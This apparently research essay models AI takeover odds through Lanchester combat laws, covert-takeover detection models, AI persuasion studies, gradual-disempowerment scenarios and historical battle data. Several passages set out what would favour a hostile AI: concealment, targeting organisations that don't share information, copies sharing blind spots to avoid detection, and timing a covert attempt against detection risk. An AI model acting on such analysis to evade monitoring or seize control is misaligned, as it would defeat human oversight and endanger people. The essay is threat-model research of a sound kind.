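A small lead also grows during the battle. If 1,100 AI units fight 1,000 equally effective defenders, the AI side starts with a 10% advantage. When 500 defenders remain, the AI side has 678 units, a 36% advantage. It has 469 units when 100 defenders remain and finishes with 458. Aimed fire alone produces this growth, without either side capturing anything from the other.

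The square in Lanchester's law determines how numbers and effectiveness combine into strength. It is unrelated to a decisiveness of 2 in the ratio form, where the weaker side still has a chance of winning. Under Lanchester's equations the weaker side always loses, which corresponds to an infinite m.

### The linear law

Lanchester's other model applies when a side can't concentrate its fire. If both sides shoot into an area without seeing their targets, a shot is more likely to hit something when there are more enemies in that area. Each side's losses then depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

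dx/dt = −b·x·y

dy/dt = −a·x·y

Dividing as before gives dx/dy = b/a, and integrating gives

a·x − b·y = a·x₀ − b·y₀

Fighting strength is now effectiveness multiplied by the number of units, not its square, so the 100 AI units need to be only three times as effective as the 300 defenders. The same law holds if units fight one-on-one duels while the others wait their turn.

An outnumbered AI with very capable units would therefore prefer conditions in which its opponents could not concentrate on it. It might attack separate organisations that don't share information, or hide so that its opponents had to search blindly. In a variant of the model for ambushes, the hidden side aims while the visible side shoots blindly. If being hidden makes fighters a thousand times as effective, 10 of them beat 100 visible ones, with five survivors. At a factor of 500, the two sides are evenly matched. Concealment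 can move the threshold a long way in the AI's favour, but in the deterministic model it is still exact.

### Adding chance

Real losses come one at a time, and some are due to chance. The stochastic version of Lanchester's model uses the same loss rates to set the probability that each side suffers the next loss. With aimed fire, that loss falls on the defenders with probability a·x/(a·x + b·y), and otherwise on the AI side. The process repeats until one side has no units left.

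If two AI units face one equally effective defender, there is a 2/3 chance that the defender is lost first and the AI side wins. Otherwise one unit remains on each side, and the AI side wins half the time. Its total chance is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 83%. Brown (1963) gave the general solution for both the linear and the square law in *Theory of Combat*, along with simpler approximations based on the normal distribution. Mathematicians call the case where all units are equally effective and anyone can shoot at anyone the OK Corral model.

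*On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (Kearney and Martin, 2019) derives the solution in a way that also explains the approximation. In the derivation, each side has its own clock, which counts down its units. While the AI side has k units left, the wait before it loses the next one is random and averages a·k, so a larger or more effective side waits longer between losses. The two clocks run independently, and the side whose clock reaches zero first loses. This method gives exactly the right probability that each successive loss falls on a given side.

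Each side's total time is the sum of many independent waits, so it roughly follows a normal distribution when the side is large. Adding up the averages gives about a·x₀²/2 for the AI side, which is the square law again. Adding up the variances gives about a²·x₀³/3. The AI side wins if its clock lasts longer, and the probability of that is approximately

P = Φ(θ), where θ = (a·x₀²/2 − b·y₀²/2) / √(a²·x₀³/3 + b²·y₀³/3)

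Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns θ into a probability. It gives 50% when θ is 0, 84% when θ is 1 and 98% when θ is 2. The numerator of θ is one side's lead in fighting strength, and the denominator is the typical size of luck's effect.

Kearney and Martin checked the formula on a fight between 12 and 10 equally effective units. The larger side's exact chance of winning is 0.768, and the formula gives 0.77. The formula is less accurate when 12 units face 8 that are twice as effective. The exact chance is then 0.575, and the formula gives 0.60.

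They also describe how the weaker side wins. It must first draw level, and from there it has a roughly even chance. Its chance of ever drawing level is therefore about twice its chance of winning. An AI side with a 5% chance of victory would draw level in about one conflict in ten and win about half of those.

### Why larger forces make the curve steeper

Suppose the defenders have N units and the AI side has slightly more, with a proportional edge of e, so that e is 0.1 for a 10% advantage. If all units are equally effective, the numerator of θ is then about e·N² and the denominator about √(2N³/3). Dividing one by the other gives

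θ ≈ e × √(3N/2)

For a given percentage edge, θ grows with the square root of the number of units. Chance variation also grows with the size of the forces, but more slowly than the lead in strength. With a 10% edge, the AI side wins about 65% of the time at 11 units against 10, and more than 99.9% of the time at 1,100 against 1,000.

This matches a ratio form whose decisiveness, m, depends on the size of the forces. Near equal strength, an extra 1% of relative power raises the chance of winning by m/4 percentage points in the ratio form and by about 0.49√N points in the stochastic Lanchester model. The two are equal when m is about 2√N. This comparison and the table below are illustrative calculations, not published results.

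| Defenders | AI side | AI's chance, normal formula | AI's chance, ratio form with m = 2√N | m | 10-90 range, normal formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 65% | 65% | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 110 | 88% | 87% | 20 | 1.23 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 63 | 1.07 |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 200 | 1.02 |

The two forms differ a little far from equal strength, where the ratio form gives the weaker side better odds.

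If each generation of AI had twice the relative power of the last, about one generation would have between a 10% and a 90% chance of winning a contest against ten defending units. With a thousand defending units, there would be only about a 10% chance that any generation fell in that range. On these assumptions, the participant who expected a narrow range of abilities would be right.

Most of the steepness arises because luck averages out in larger forces, not because aimed fire magnifies a lead. Under the linear law with equally effective units, θ is about e × √(N/2). The curve is therefore less steep than under the square law by a factor of 1.7, but its steepness still grows with the square root of N. The larger side wins 59% of the time with 11 units against 10, and 98.5% of the time with 1,100 against 1,000.

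How an AI gains strength also matters somewhat. Under the square law, making each unit 10% more effective is worth about half as much as adding 10% more units. That improvement in effectiveness gives the AI side a 97% chance of winning when each side has 1,000 units, but only 57% when each has 10.

All these results assume that each side has many units, that each loss is independent of the others, that the fight continues until one side has nothing left, and that the units' effectiveness stays fixed. How well Lanchester's laws fit real battles is an empirical question. Even if battles between armies meet these assumptions, a conflict with AI could break any of them.

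### If one side gives up early

*Discrete Lanchester Attrition Models* (Hankin, 2024) studies fleets of equally effective battleships that surrender as a precaution. If fleets surrender as soon as they are two ships behind, a fleet of n ships that starts one ship ahead wins with probability (3n − 1)/(4n − 2), which approaches 3/4 as n grows. If they hold out until they are three ships behind, numerical evidence suggests that the probability approaches 2/3.

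If neither side surrenders, a lead of one ship matters less as the fleets grow. Hankin's exact results give the larger fleet an 83% chance of winning at 2 ships against 1, and a 66% chance at 9 against 8. By Kearney and Martin's formula, the chance would be about 51.5% at 1,000 against 999.

Hankin's rule shortens the fight but makes the curve steeper, because a fleet that surrenders gives up its chance of a comeback. Against a fleet of 1,000, the probability of winning rises from zero with 998 ships to one with 1,002, an increase in relative power of only 0.4%.

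The outcome is much less certain if each side gives up after a fixed number of losses, however the enemy is doing. Suppose 1,100 AI units fight 1,000 defenders and each side gives up after losing ten. In an illustrative calculation, the AI side wins only 58% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% in a fight to the end. The certainty of the outcome depends on how many independent losses happen before the conflict is decided, so even a huge force can face a very uncertain contest if it won't accept many losses.

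A takeover attempt could be fought to the end or stop early. People who expected permanent disempowerment would have good reason to keep fighting after heavy losses, though a single company or government might settle much sooner. A covert attempt could end as soon as someone noticed it. A single loss would then decide the outcome, and the square-root rule would give no reason to expect a sharp threshold. A losing AI might also hide instead of fighting to the last unit, and Lanchester's equations don't allow for retreat.

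### What counts as a unit

The losses that matter to the AI side are of things it can't quickly replace, such as data centres, power supplies, robots, access to particular networks and the cooperation of particular people. Deleting one copy of the AI does very little damage if its side can start another in seconds. So an AI that runs as a million copies doesn't necessarily have an N of a million, which would make the threshold almost exact.

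There might be only a few of these. Hankin's table puts the chance of beating four defending ships at 8% with two ships, 26% with three, 72% with five, 86% with six and 94% with seven. The 10-90 range is therefore a factor of about 3, so the curve is steeper than the raffle's but far from a step. If the conflict depended on whether the AI side could hold four large data centres, this table would be a better guide than the million-copy figure.

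The number of units, N, also depends partly on how we choose to describe the conflict. N is much higher if we count servers instead of data centres, and much higher again if we count chips. But if a power cut shuts down a whole data centre, its chips don't fail independently, and the data centre is the right unit.

### Copies that share the same flaws

Copies of one AI model have the same weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so they probably share the same weaknesses. If defenders find an input that confuses one copy, it will probably confuse the others. No single message can disable every soldier in an army, even though soldiers share fears and blind spots.

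The effect on the curve depends on how the shared flaw works. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the defenders find a way to shut down every copy at once, and that otherwise the two sides fight with thousands of units each. The AI side's chance of winning jumps from almost zero to 70% near the point of equal strength, and stays there however strong it becomes. The threshold is as sharp as before, but the AI never gets a decisive strategic advantage in the sense of near-certain success.

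Shared luck that varies in size does smooth the curve. Suppose, for illustration, that a single random factor multiplies the effective number of AI units. It might reflect how well the AI's methods happened to work against defenders it had never fought. If the factor's logarithm is normally distributed, and the factor falls between about 0.6 and 1.65 two times out of three, the 10-90 range is about 3.6 whether each side has a thousand units or a million. Adding more copies doesn't average the luck out, because every copy shares it. A 10% edge gives the AI side only a 58% chance of winning.

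Some of this is uncertainty about power rather than inherent chance. If a model has a fatal flaw that nobody knows about, fighting the same conflict again would give the same result. But chance could affect whether someone discovers the flaw in time.

Defenders also share flaws. Many organisations use the same operating systems and cloud providers, and they might rely on copies of one AI model for defence. A weakness in that AI model would affect all of them at once. Correlated losses on either side make the large N in Lanchester's model misleading.

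Copies also affect whether an attempt gets as far as a fight. Barak argues that even if every copy correctly calculated whether to escape, some might get caught. If 100 copies each had an independent 1% chance of detection, there would be a 63% chance that people caught at least one. If the copies shared blind spots and skills at hiding, they might all go undetected or all get caught, and the chance of people catching any could stay close to 1%. So the similarity that gives defenders a way to stop every copy could also help the copies go unnoticed beforehand.

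### If effectiveness changes during the fight

Lanchester's models fix a and b at the start, but in a conflict with AI, defenders would patch the software flaws the AI was using, and the AI would look for new ones. The power ratio on the first day would then be a poorer guide to the outcome.

The timing of these changes matters a great deal under the square law. With 1,100 AI units against 1,000 defenders, the defenders need to become just over 21% more effective at the start to win. If they learn only after they are down to 700 units, the AI side still has 837, and the defenders need to become about 43% more effective. Defenders who learn slowly could therefore lose a conflict that they would have won if they had made the same improvement a little earlier.

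An AI that could improve itself or capture its opponents' resources during the conflict would gain from the same effect. If both sides adapt quickly and unpredictably, the outcome depends partly on which side happens to learn what first. This luck doesn't average out over thousands of separate losses, so the probability of winning rises more gradually with the sides' initial relative power.

A side's combat strength might also level off once it has enough units, for example if an AI had more copies than useful targets. Kearney and Martin describe a version of the model in which this happens. In large fights, the square law then becomes the linear law. By the calculation above, the curve would be less steep by a factor of up to 1.7, but with many independent losses it would still be close to a threshold.

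## The case that no single measure of power fits covert, persuasive or institutional takeover

The ratio form and Lanchester's equations both assume an open conflict between two sides of known strength. People who hold the third position think that many plausible takeovers would look nothing like this. An AI might gain control before anyone noticed, talk people into handing it over, or receive it bit by bit from institutions that found AI useful. In that case, it makes little sense to ask whether the odds of takeover rise gradually or jump, because no single quantity measures relative power and sometimes there is no distinct event to assign odds to.

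### What contest models take for granted

Contest models usually rest on five assumptions, and each of them is doubtful for some kind of takeover.

| Assumption | Where it is doubtful |
|---|---|
| Each side's power is one number | An AI might be far ahead in hacking and far behind in physical force |
| Both sides know that a contest is on | In a covert takeover, only the AI knows |
| Both sides commit effort | People who have noticed nothing, or who hand over control willingly, do not resist |
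| The prize is fixed | The authority at stake grows as institutions delegate more to AI |
| The ranking of contestants is consistent | A might beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A |

Economists already know how to relax some of these assumptions. In the innovation tournament that Jia and colleagues describe, for instance, the prize is not fixed, because the best idea tends to be worth more when the firms together run more experiments. Defenders of the third position therefore have to show that relaxing the assumptions leaves no useful curve relating odds to relative power, which is a stronger claim than that the assumptions are unrealistic.

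### Covert takeover

Defenders who don't know about a takeover attempt commit nothing to resisting it, so the ratio form implies that even an AI that would struggle to run a small business is certain to win, which is absurd. The formula leaves out how long the preparation takes and whether anyone notices in time, which matter most in a covert attempt.

A two-stage model can include this. In the illustrative version here, an AI first prepares in secret, and people either notice or don't. An open conflict follows, with a decisiveness of 3. Defenders caught by surprise have a usable strength of 1, and defenders who had time to prepare have a strength of 10. If s is the AI's chance of escaping notice and A is its strength, its overall chance of success is

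P = s × W(A) + (1 − s) × W(A/10), where W(r) = r³ / (1 + r³)

| Strength of the AI side | 10% chance of escaping notice | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| 3 | 12% | 50% | 87% |
| 5 | 20% | 55% | 90% |
| 10 | 55% | 75% | 95% |
| 30 | 97% | 98% | over 99% |

In the middle column, the probability of takeover climbs to about 50%, levels off, and climbs again once the AI is strong enough to beat defenders who are ready for it. Raising the AI's strength from 3 to 5 adds only about 6 percentage points. Raising its chance of escaping notice from 50% to 90% would add about 37 points at a strength of 3.

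The 10-90 range in that column is about 25, compared with 4.3 for the open conflict alone. Most of the randomness came from whether anyone noticed, but someone who saw only the AI's strength and the final results would estimate a decisiveness of about 1.4 and wrongly conclude that the fighting itself was very unpredictable.

Timing causes a further problem. Suppose the AI starts with a strength of 1 and doubles it every month it stays hidden, while people have a 20% chance each month of noticing and stopping it. Its chance of success is 50% if it acts at once, 71% if it plans to wait one month, 63% for two months and 51% for three. It would be four times as strong in a conflict after three months as after one, but its overall chance of success is lower. If the monthly chance of detection is 40%, its best chance of success is 53%.

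A defender of contest models could reply that people always commit some effort, because they pay for audits, access controls and security staff before they know of any particular threat. These precautions act like the headstarts in Yu's contest functions. That seems right, but it implies two contests, one over detection and one over control, and an AI could be strong in one and weak in the other.

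### What the persuasion experiments found

Persuasion involves a third party, the audience, whose decision determines the outcome. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was an AI or a person.

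The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, top performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. The AI beat the canvassers by 5.9 points and the ordinary workers by 8.2.

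Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limited AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect was 4.2 points smaller. Across all the groups, the effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. If that pattern continued, tripling the claims again to about 110 would add only about four more points, a gradual increase.

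In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers. But most of the effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. When the researchers offered the donors a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect.

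Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to covert influence. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

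So concealment did not help the persuader much here, probably because the chatbot had to wait for users to raise the subject. Results from other experiments are mixed on whether knowing that an AI is trying to persuade them makes people harder to persuade. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that a warning did not detectably weaken an AI's effect on belief in conspiracy theories, but removing its facts and counterarguments did. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive on British policy if people first saw its intent and its exact instructions, while a simple label made little difference.

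### From changing opinions to gaining power

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that these laboratory effects have not appeared in real politics. In the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence, since polls can be wrong for many reasons and an advertisement is not a conversation. Tadepalli also reports that when one campaign sent voters text messages from a chatbot, only 1.7% replied. This seems to be stronger evidence, because an AI that persuades most of the people it talks to still achieves little if hardly anyone talks to it.

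Neither of the persuasion studies measured anything close to seizing power. The participants were volunteers with little at stake, and the researchers measured average changes in opinion or small donations. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that an AI's effects on attitudes and on actions can be uncorrelated. A takeover by persuasion might depend on whether a few people with unusual authority would do something that their job forbids and that could harm them.

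How an institution divides authority could matter more than how persuasive the AI is. Suppose an AI has an independent 5% chance of persuading any given official to break the rules. If any one of 20 officials would be enough, it succeeds 64% of the time. If it needs three particular officials, it succeeds about once in 8,000 attempts. Doubling its chance with each official raises these figures to 88% and one in 1,000. We could infer almost nothing about either case from an average shift in public opinion.

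### A contest function for persuasion

Persuasion doesn't lie outside contest theory altogether. Jia and colleagues describe a derivation by Skaperdas and Vaidya in which the two sides of a trial spend effort on producing evidence. A judge begins with some belief about the defendant's guilt and updates it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (evidence for / evidence against)^μ

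The exponent μ measures how strongly the judge responds to the balance of evidence. Jia and colleagues justify this power law with experiments in which people's sense of brightness or loudness follows a similar rule.

For an example closer to takeover, suppose a company's board is deciding whether to give an AI control of a power grid. The board starts with a 10% belief that this is a good idea, and μ is 1. If the case in favour is three times as strong as the case against, the board's belief rises to 25%. It reaches 50% at nine times as strong and 90% at 81 times. If the board approves with a probability equal to its belief, its chance of approving follows the raffle rule with a handicap for the AI side.

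The curve changes if the board always approves once its belief passes 50%. If both sides know the board's starting belief, the AI's chance of success jumps from 0 to 1 when its case becomes more than nine times as strong as the opposing case. If neither side knows the starting belief and every value is equally likely, the AI's odds follow the raffle rule again. Skaperdas and Vaidya also get a difference form when effort affects the chance of finding evidence rather than its strength.

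I think this rebuts the claim that contest functions apply only to fighting. However, A and B now measure evidence, and an AI's advantage in evidence could be very different from its advantage in computing power or weapons. The derivation also assumes an audience that hears both sides. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI and the humans argued for the same positions in separate conversations, so the results show how much each could persuade people who heard no opposing argument, not which would win a debate.

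In the derivation, the side telling the truth has an advantage because it can produce more evidence with the same effort. This might not protect people much, since Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

### Institutional takeover

Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways that people might lose control without losing a war. In the first, governments and companies use AI widely for work such as policing and management, and train it to improve things they can measure, such as the number of reported crimes. These measures drift away from what people want, and people gradually lose the ability to notice or correct this. In the second, AI systems that seek influence spread through the economy, and a crisis such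 as a war or a natural disaster sets off a chain of failures that people can't recover from.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human control that comes from ordinary incentives. For example, a firm that lets AI make more of its decisions might outcompete one that doesn't, which would pressure its rivals to do the same. The paper stresses that this could happen even if AI systems did what their designers intended.

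A gradual loss of control may involve no takeover attempt, in which case a contest function has nothing to describe. People could lose all say over their future even if the risk of a successful takeover attempt were zero. The sides are also hard to identify, because the people losing authority are often the ones giving it away. The prize changes over time too. An AI that schedules a hospital's operations has little power at first, but it has much more once nobody remembers how to run the hospital without it.

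A low probability of a successful attempt would therefore offer little reassurance. Christiano's second story is a partial exception, because it ends in a recognisable crisis whose outcome might depend on relative power at the time.

### A model with no handoff

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a model in 2026 that includes both of Christiano's processes. It divides the AI labour that builds future AI into cooperative labour, which makes the next generation easier to oversee, and uncooperative labour, which makes it harder to oversee. Each kind tends to reproduce itself. Human developers and cooperative AIs also create some uncooperative AI by accident, and EleutherAI calls this leakage. Developers detect some of the uncooperative work through monitoring and fix some of what they detect.

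Let u be the uncooperative share of AI labour. As AI labour grows, u moves towards the uncooperative share of new production. Once human labour is too small to matter, uncooperative production is

(1 − f) × (u + k × (1 − u))

where k is the leakage rate and f is the fraction that developers catch and fix. This version uses EleutherAI's central assumption that both pools reproduce equally well.

On EleutherAI's central estimates, u begins at 5% and settles at about 25%. In its equations, when u is 25%, the existing uncooperative pool contributes 0.25, and leakage of 6.2% from the other 75% adds about 0.05. Developers catch and fix about 19% of that total, which leaves 0.24. Because they discard some of the work they catch, all new production comes to about 0.96. The 0.24 is 25% of this, so u stays at 25%.

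This 25% is a share of labour, not a probability of takeover, and it depends on very uncertain inputs. For example, EleutherAI assumes that monitors now catch half of all misbehaviour and that all misbehaviour can reproduce itself, which isn't true today. If only a tenth of it could, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5%. EleutherAI counts any share over 10% as high risk, and the share stayed below that in 35% of the scenarios it sampled. On the central estimates, roughly tripling the monitoring would also keep the share below 10%.

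Failure in this model is generally smooth. No single handoff decides whether people keep control, and nothing special happens when AI labour overtakes human labour. On the central path, the uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years after that point and takes more than five years to pass 20%. However, EleutherAI notes that the smoothness comes partly from holding the model's rates constant, and that a sudden jump in leakage produces an abrupt failure. The model also isn't built for two pools of similar size that actively fight each other, so it can't show whether the final loss of control would be gradual.

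A smooth path can also hide a sharp threshold. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a short guide to the model, explains that small changes to the central estimates tip the outcome into a full takeover. Two worlds with almost the same leakage rate could therefore show similar, reassuringly gradual curves of uncooperative labour for years, even if only one ends in a full takeover.

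### When several kinds of power do not reduce to one

The assumption of a consistent ranking can fail even in open conflict. In this invented example, an AI, an elected government and an army each have six units of power, divided among three areas. Whoever is stronger in two of the three areas wins.

| | Hacking | Public support | Physical force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Government | 1 | 3 | 2 |
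| Army | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The army beats the government on hacking and physical force. The government beats the AI on public support and physical force. But the AI beats the army on hacking and public support. If power were a single number, the army's would have to be higher than the government's, the government's higher than the AI's, and the AI's higher than the army's, which is impossible.

Adding luck doesn't solve this. If each area is a separate ratio-form contest with a decisiveness of 3, each of these winners has a 70% chance of winning. The three winners' odds then multiply to about 12, but in a ratio form with one strength per contestant they must multiply to exactly 1, because every strength cancels out.

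The way an AI becomes stronger also matters. If it gains two units in hacking, it still loses to the government, because it was already ahead in hacking, but if it gains two units in physical force, it wins. Both changes raise its total power from six to eight, so the same total would give two different chances of winning. An AI could also lose to an elected government but defeat the army that later overthrew that government, even though the AI's own abilities hadn't changed.

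### Where a power ratio still works

The AI's chances can still follow a single curve if the opponent stays the same and the AI grows in a fixed pattern. In the example above, if the AI's three strengths grow in proportion, it beats the government once each has grown by more than 50%. A military conflict might come close to this if both sides keep roughly the same mix of weapons, computing power and support. The slope would apply only to that opponent and pattern of growth, so a curve from one war could be a poor guide to another.

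A power ratio can also describe one stage of a longer route to takeover. In the two-stage model of covert takeover, it gives the chance of winning after the conflict becomes open. EleutherAI's model also uses the raffle rule, but applies it to detection instead of combat. Monitors detect a fraction M/(M + E) of misbehaviour, where M is the accumulated stock of monitoring methods and E is everything that makes misbehaviour hard to see.

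Even a gradual loss of control could end in a contest if people tried to take back authority they had delegated to AI systems. A contest function could then treat people as the challengers and give their chance of success at different dates. It would need to account for how much they depended on those systems, because switching off an AI that runs the food supply weakens both sides.

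## How steep the curve is in recorded battles and wars

Historians have recorded the winner and the size of both armies for hundreds of battles, so economists can estimate decisiveness (m) from these records instead of picking a convenient value, but few have done so. The available estimates range from roughly 0.5 to 3.4, and much of the spread seems to come from how each researcher measured power.

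### Why decisiveness is hard to estimate

Nobody can observe an army's effort directly. Jia and colleagues note that researchers use substitutes, such as the number of soldiers or even casualties, which leave out morale, intelligence and logistics. When a substitute is only loosely related to real strength, the estimated curve will usually be flatter than the true one.

Effort also depends on how the contest is going. Hao Jia had this problem when fitting contest functions to professional basketball games. A coach whose team is far ahead after three quarters often rests the best players, so the winner's effort over the whole game looks lower than the effort that won it. Jia therefore dropped every game in which one team led by 20 points or more at that stage. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, describe the same problem in war, where an army sure of victory may commit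 less and an army with no hope may give up.

Weak sides also avoid fights they expect to lose. A commander whose enemy has five times as many soldiers will usually retreat or surrender, unless something makes up for the numbers, such as a fortress or much better troops. In the lopsided battles that did take place, the smaller army therefore tended to be unusually strong for its size. This makes numbers look less decisive than they would be if armies met at random.

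Even good data may not show which formula is right. Jia and colleagues report that researchers in fields with far more data than military history have struggled to tell the logit curve from the probit, and that one survey concluded that telling them apart would take an unrealistic amount of data. The choice of formula makes little difference near equal strength but a large one when the AI side is weak. For example, a normal curve can be chosen to agree with the raffle rule at 10% and 90%. If the AI side has 1/729 of its opponents' strength, its chance of winning is 1 in 730 under the raffle rule and about 1 in 16,500 under that normal curve.

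### Battles of the seventeenth century

Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, fitted both the ratio form and the difference form to 315 European battles, including 64 from the Thirty Years' War and 108 from the War of the Spanish Succession. The average army had about 21,000 soldiers. Each battle has a winner and a loser, so Hwang randomly chose which side's result to use. He then estimated how the chance of winning depended on the number of soldiers on each side, adjusting for which armies were fighting and in which war.

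The estimate of m is 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.47 to 0.94. On this curve, an army twice the size of its enemy wins 62% of the time, and the 10-90 range is about 515. When Hwang used both armies' results from every battle, m rose to 0.80 and the 10-90 range fell to about 240, which is a steeper curve but still flatter than the raffle's.

The ratio form fits these battles better than the difference form. By Hwang's figures, their results are about 300,000 times as probable under the best-fitting ratio form as under the difference form. But the ratio form is only slightly better at predicting who wins. It was right in 68% of battles, compared with 65% for the difference form.

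Hwang also fitted a more general function with an extra parameter, ρ, that becomes the difference form when ρ is 0 and the ratio form when ρ is 1. The estimate of ρ is 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22. In this function, the log of the odds at a given power ratio grows with army size raised to the power 1 − ρ, so the square-root rule from the stochastic Lanchester model requires a ρ of about 0.5. The estimate is almost three standard errors higher, and it provides no evidence that large battles were more predictable than small ones at the same power ratio.

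The estimated value of m is even further from the model's prediction. With 21,000 soldiers on each side, the rule that m is about 2√N gives an m of 290, roughly 400 times the estimate from real battles. The most likely reason is that armies did not fight to the last soldier and that their losses were not independent, since a panic or one bad order could put thousands of soldiers out of action at once.

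### Battles of the Second World War

Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel, founded an organisation that compiled data on battles since 1600. For the Second World War, the data include the ratio of the two sides' combat power, a score that reflects weapons and conditions as well as troop numbers. Hwang fitted the ratio form to 188 such observations and found an m of 3.42. With that m, the 10-90 range is 3.6, and a side with twice its enemy's combat power wins 91% of the time. Hwang could not test the difference form because the data don't include the two sides' separate scores.

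The estimate is probably less precise than it looks. The smallest ratio in the sample, 0.1326, is the reciprocal of the largest, 7.54, and the median is 1. This suggests that the sample counts each of 94 engagements twice, once from each side. If so, the 95% confidence interval for m is about 1.5 to 5.3 rather than 2.1 to 4.7.

Hwang infers from the contrast between the two periods that only modern battles give a great advantage to a slightly stronger side. That may be right, but the two samples also measure power differently. A count of soldiers misses much of what makes an army strong, and a combat power score includes more of it. Dupuy also worked out his scores long after the battles, when he knew who had won. If this knowledge influenced the scores even slightly, an m of 3.42 is too high.

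### Leadership, morale and how armies fight

Jia and Skaperdas report a 2002 study by Ralph Rotte and Christoph Schmidt that used Dupuy's data from 1600 onwards to explain when attackers win. The average attacker had 2.2 times the defender's forces. Increasing that ratio from 2.2 to 3.2 raised the attacker's chance of winning by only about 5 percentage points. Better leadership raised it by 45 points, better morale by 27, better intelligence by 26 and surprise by 14. Technology made no detectable difference.

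An m of about 0.5 would produce the same slope in the force ratio if an average attacker had a 30% to 70% chance of winning. The table compares this with Hwang's estimates. The last two columns and the m in the bottom row are illustrative calculations from the published results.

| Battles | Measure of power | m | 10-90 range | Chance of winning at 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventeenth century (Hwang) | Soldiers | 0.70 | 515 | 62% |
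| The same, with both armies' results | Soldiers | 0.80 | 240 | 64% |
| Second World War (Hwang) | Combat power | 3.42 | 3.6 | 91% |
| Since 1600 (Rotte and Schmidt) | Force ratio, with leadership, morale and other factors held fixed | About 0.5 | About 6,600 | 59% |

The figures for leadership and morale may be biased, because the historians who rated them knew the outcomes and might well have credited the winner with better leaders. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, who also used these data, argue that the bias is not severe. If it were, they say, nearly every rating would correlate strongly with victory, and few do. This argument is weaker for leadership, which shows the largest effect, than for technology, which shows none.

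Dupuy studied 81 engagements between German and Allied forces in 1943 and 1944. According to Hwang's summary, he concluded that the Germans consistently fought more effectively than the Allies. The political scientist Stephen Biddle goes further in *Military Power* (2004), arguing that doctrine and tactics, which he calls force employment, are a key factor in who wins modern battles, and that superior numbers can sometimes be almost irrelevant.

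Biddle's argument is compatible with a curve that is an exact step, where the stronger side always wins, if strength includes force employment as well as size. If force employment multiplies an army's strength by five, a small army that uses its forces well can beat one four times its size every time, because it is the stronger of the two. For AI, a comparable factor might be how well many copies coordinate, which a count of computer chips would leave out.

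### Fitting Lanchester's laws to single battles

Analysts have also tested Lanchester's equations on individual battles. Hwang cites studies from 1954 and 1972 that confirmed the equations with data from the US capture of Iwo Jima in 1945. Analysts later applied them to the 1943 battle of Kursk, on the Eastern Front, and to the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944. Liang and Zhong (2025), in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, call some of these results unsatisfactory because the simulated battles diverged from the real ones.

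A perfect fit would show that the equations describe how losses built up during one battle. It would not show that the stronger side always wins, because one battle has only one winner. Analysts also usually estimate each side's effectiveness from the same losses they want to explain, so no single result could contradict the square law. If 100 units beat 300, the law implies that each of the 100 was more than nine times as effective as each of the 300. A test would need effectiveness scores from before the fighting, for many battles.

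### The 3:1 rule

According to an old military rule of thumb, an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win. Liang and Zhong list the main objections to it. People disagree about what counts as a unit of strength, the evidence is thin, and nobody has derived the rule rigorously.

The rule is also more about the curve's position than its steepness, since a defensive advantage only shifts the curve sideways. Estimating steepness from a win rate at 3:1 requires an assumption about which ratio gives an even chance. Suppose attackers with three times the defender's strength win 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. If equal forces have equal chances, then 3^m = 9 and m is 2. If an attacker instead needs a ratio of 1.5 for an even chance, the same win rate implies an m of about 3.2.

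Small samples are just as much of a problem. If the 90% came from 18 wins in 20 battles, the true rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Assuming equally strong sides have equal chances of winning, m could then be anywhere from 0.7 to 4.0. That range includes both of Hwang's main estimates, so 20 battles are too few to tell a 10-90 range of 3 from one of more than 500.

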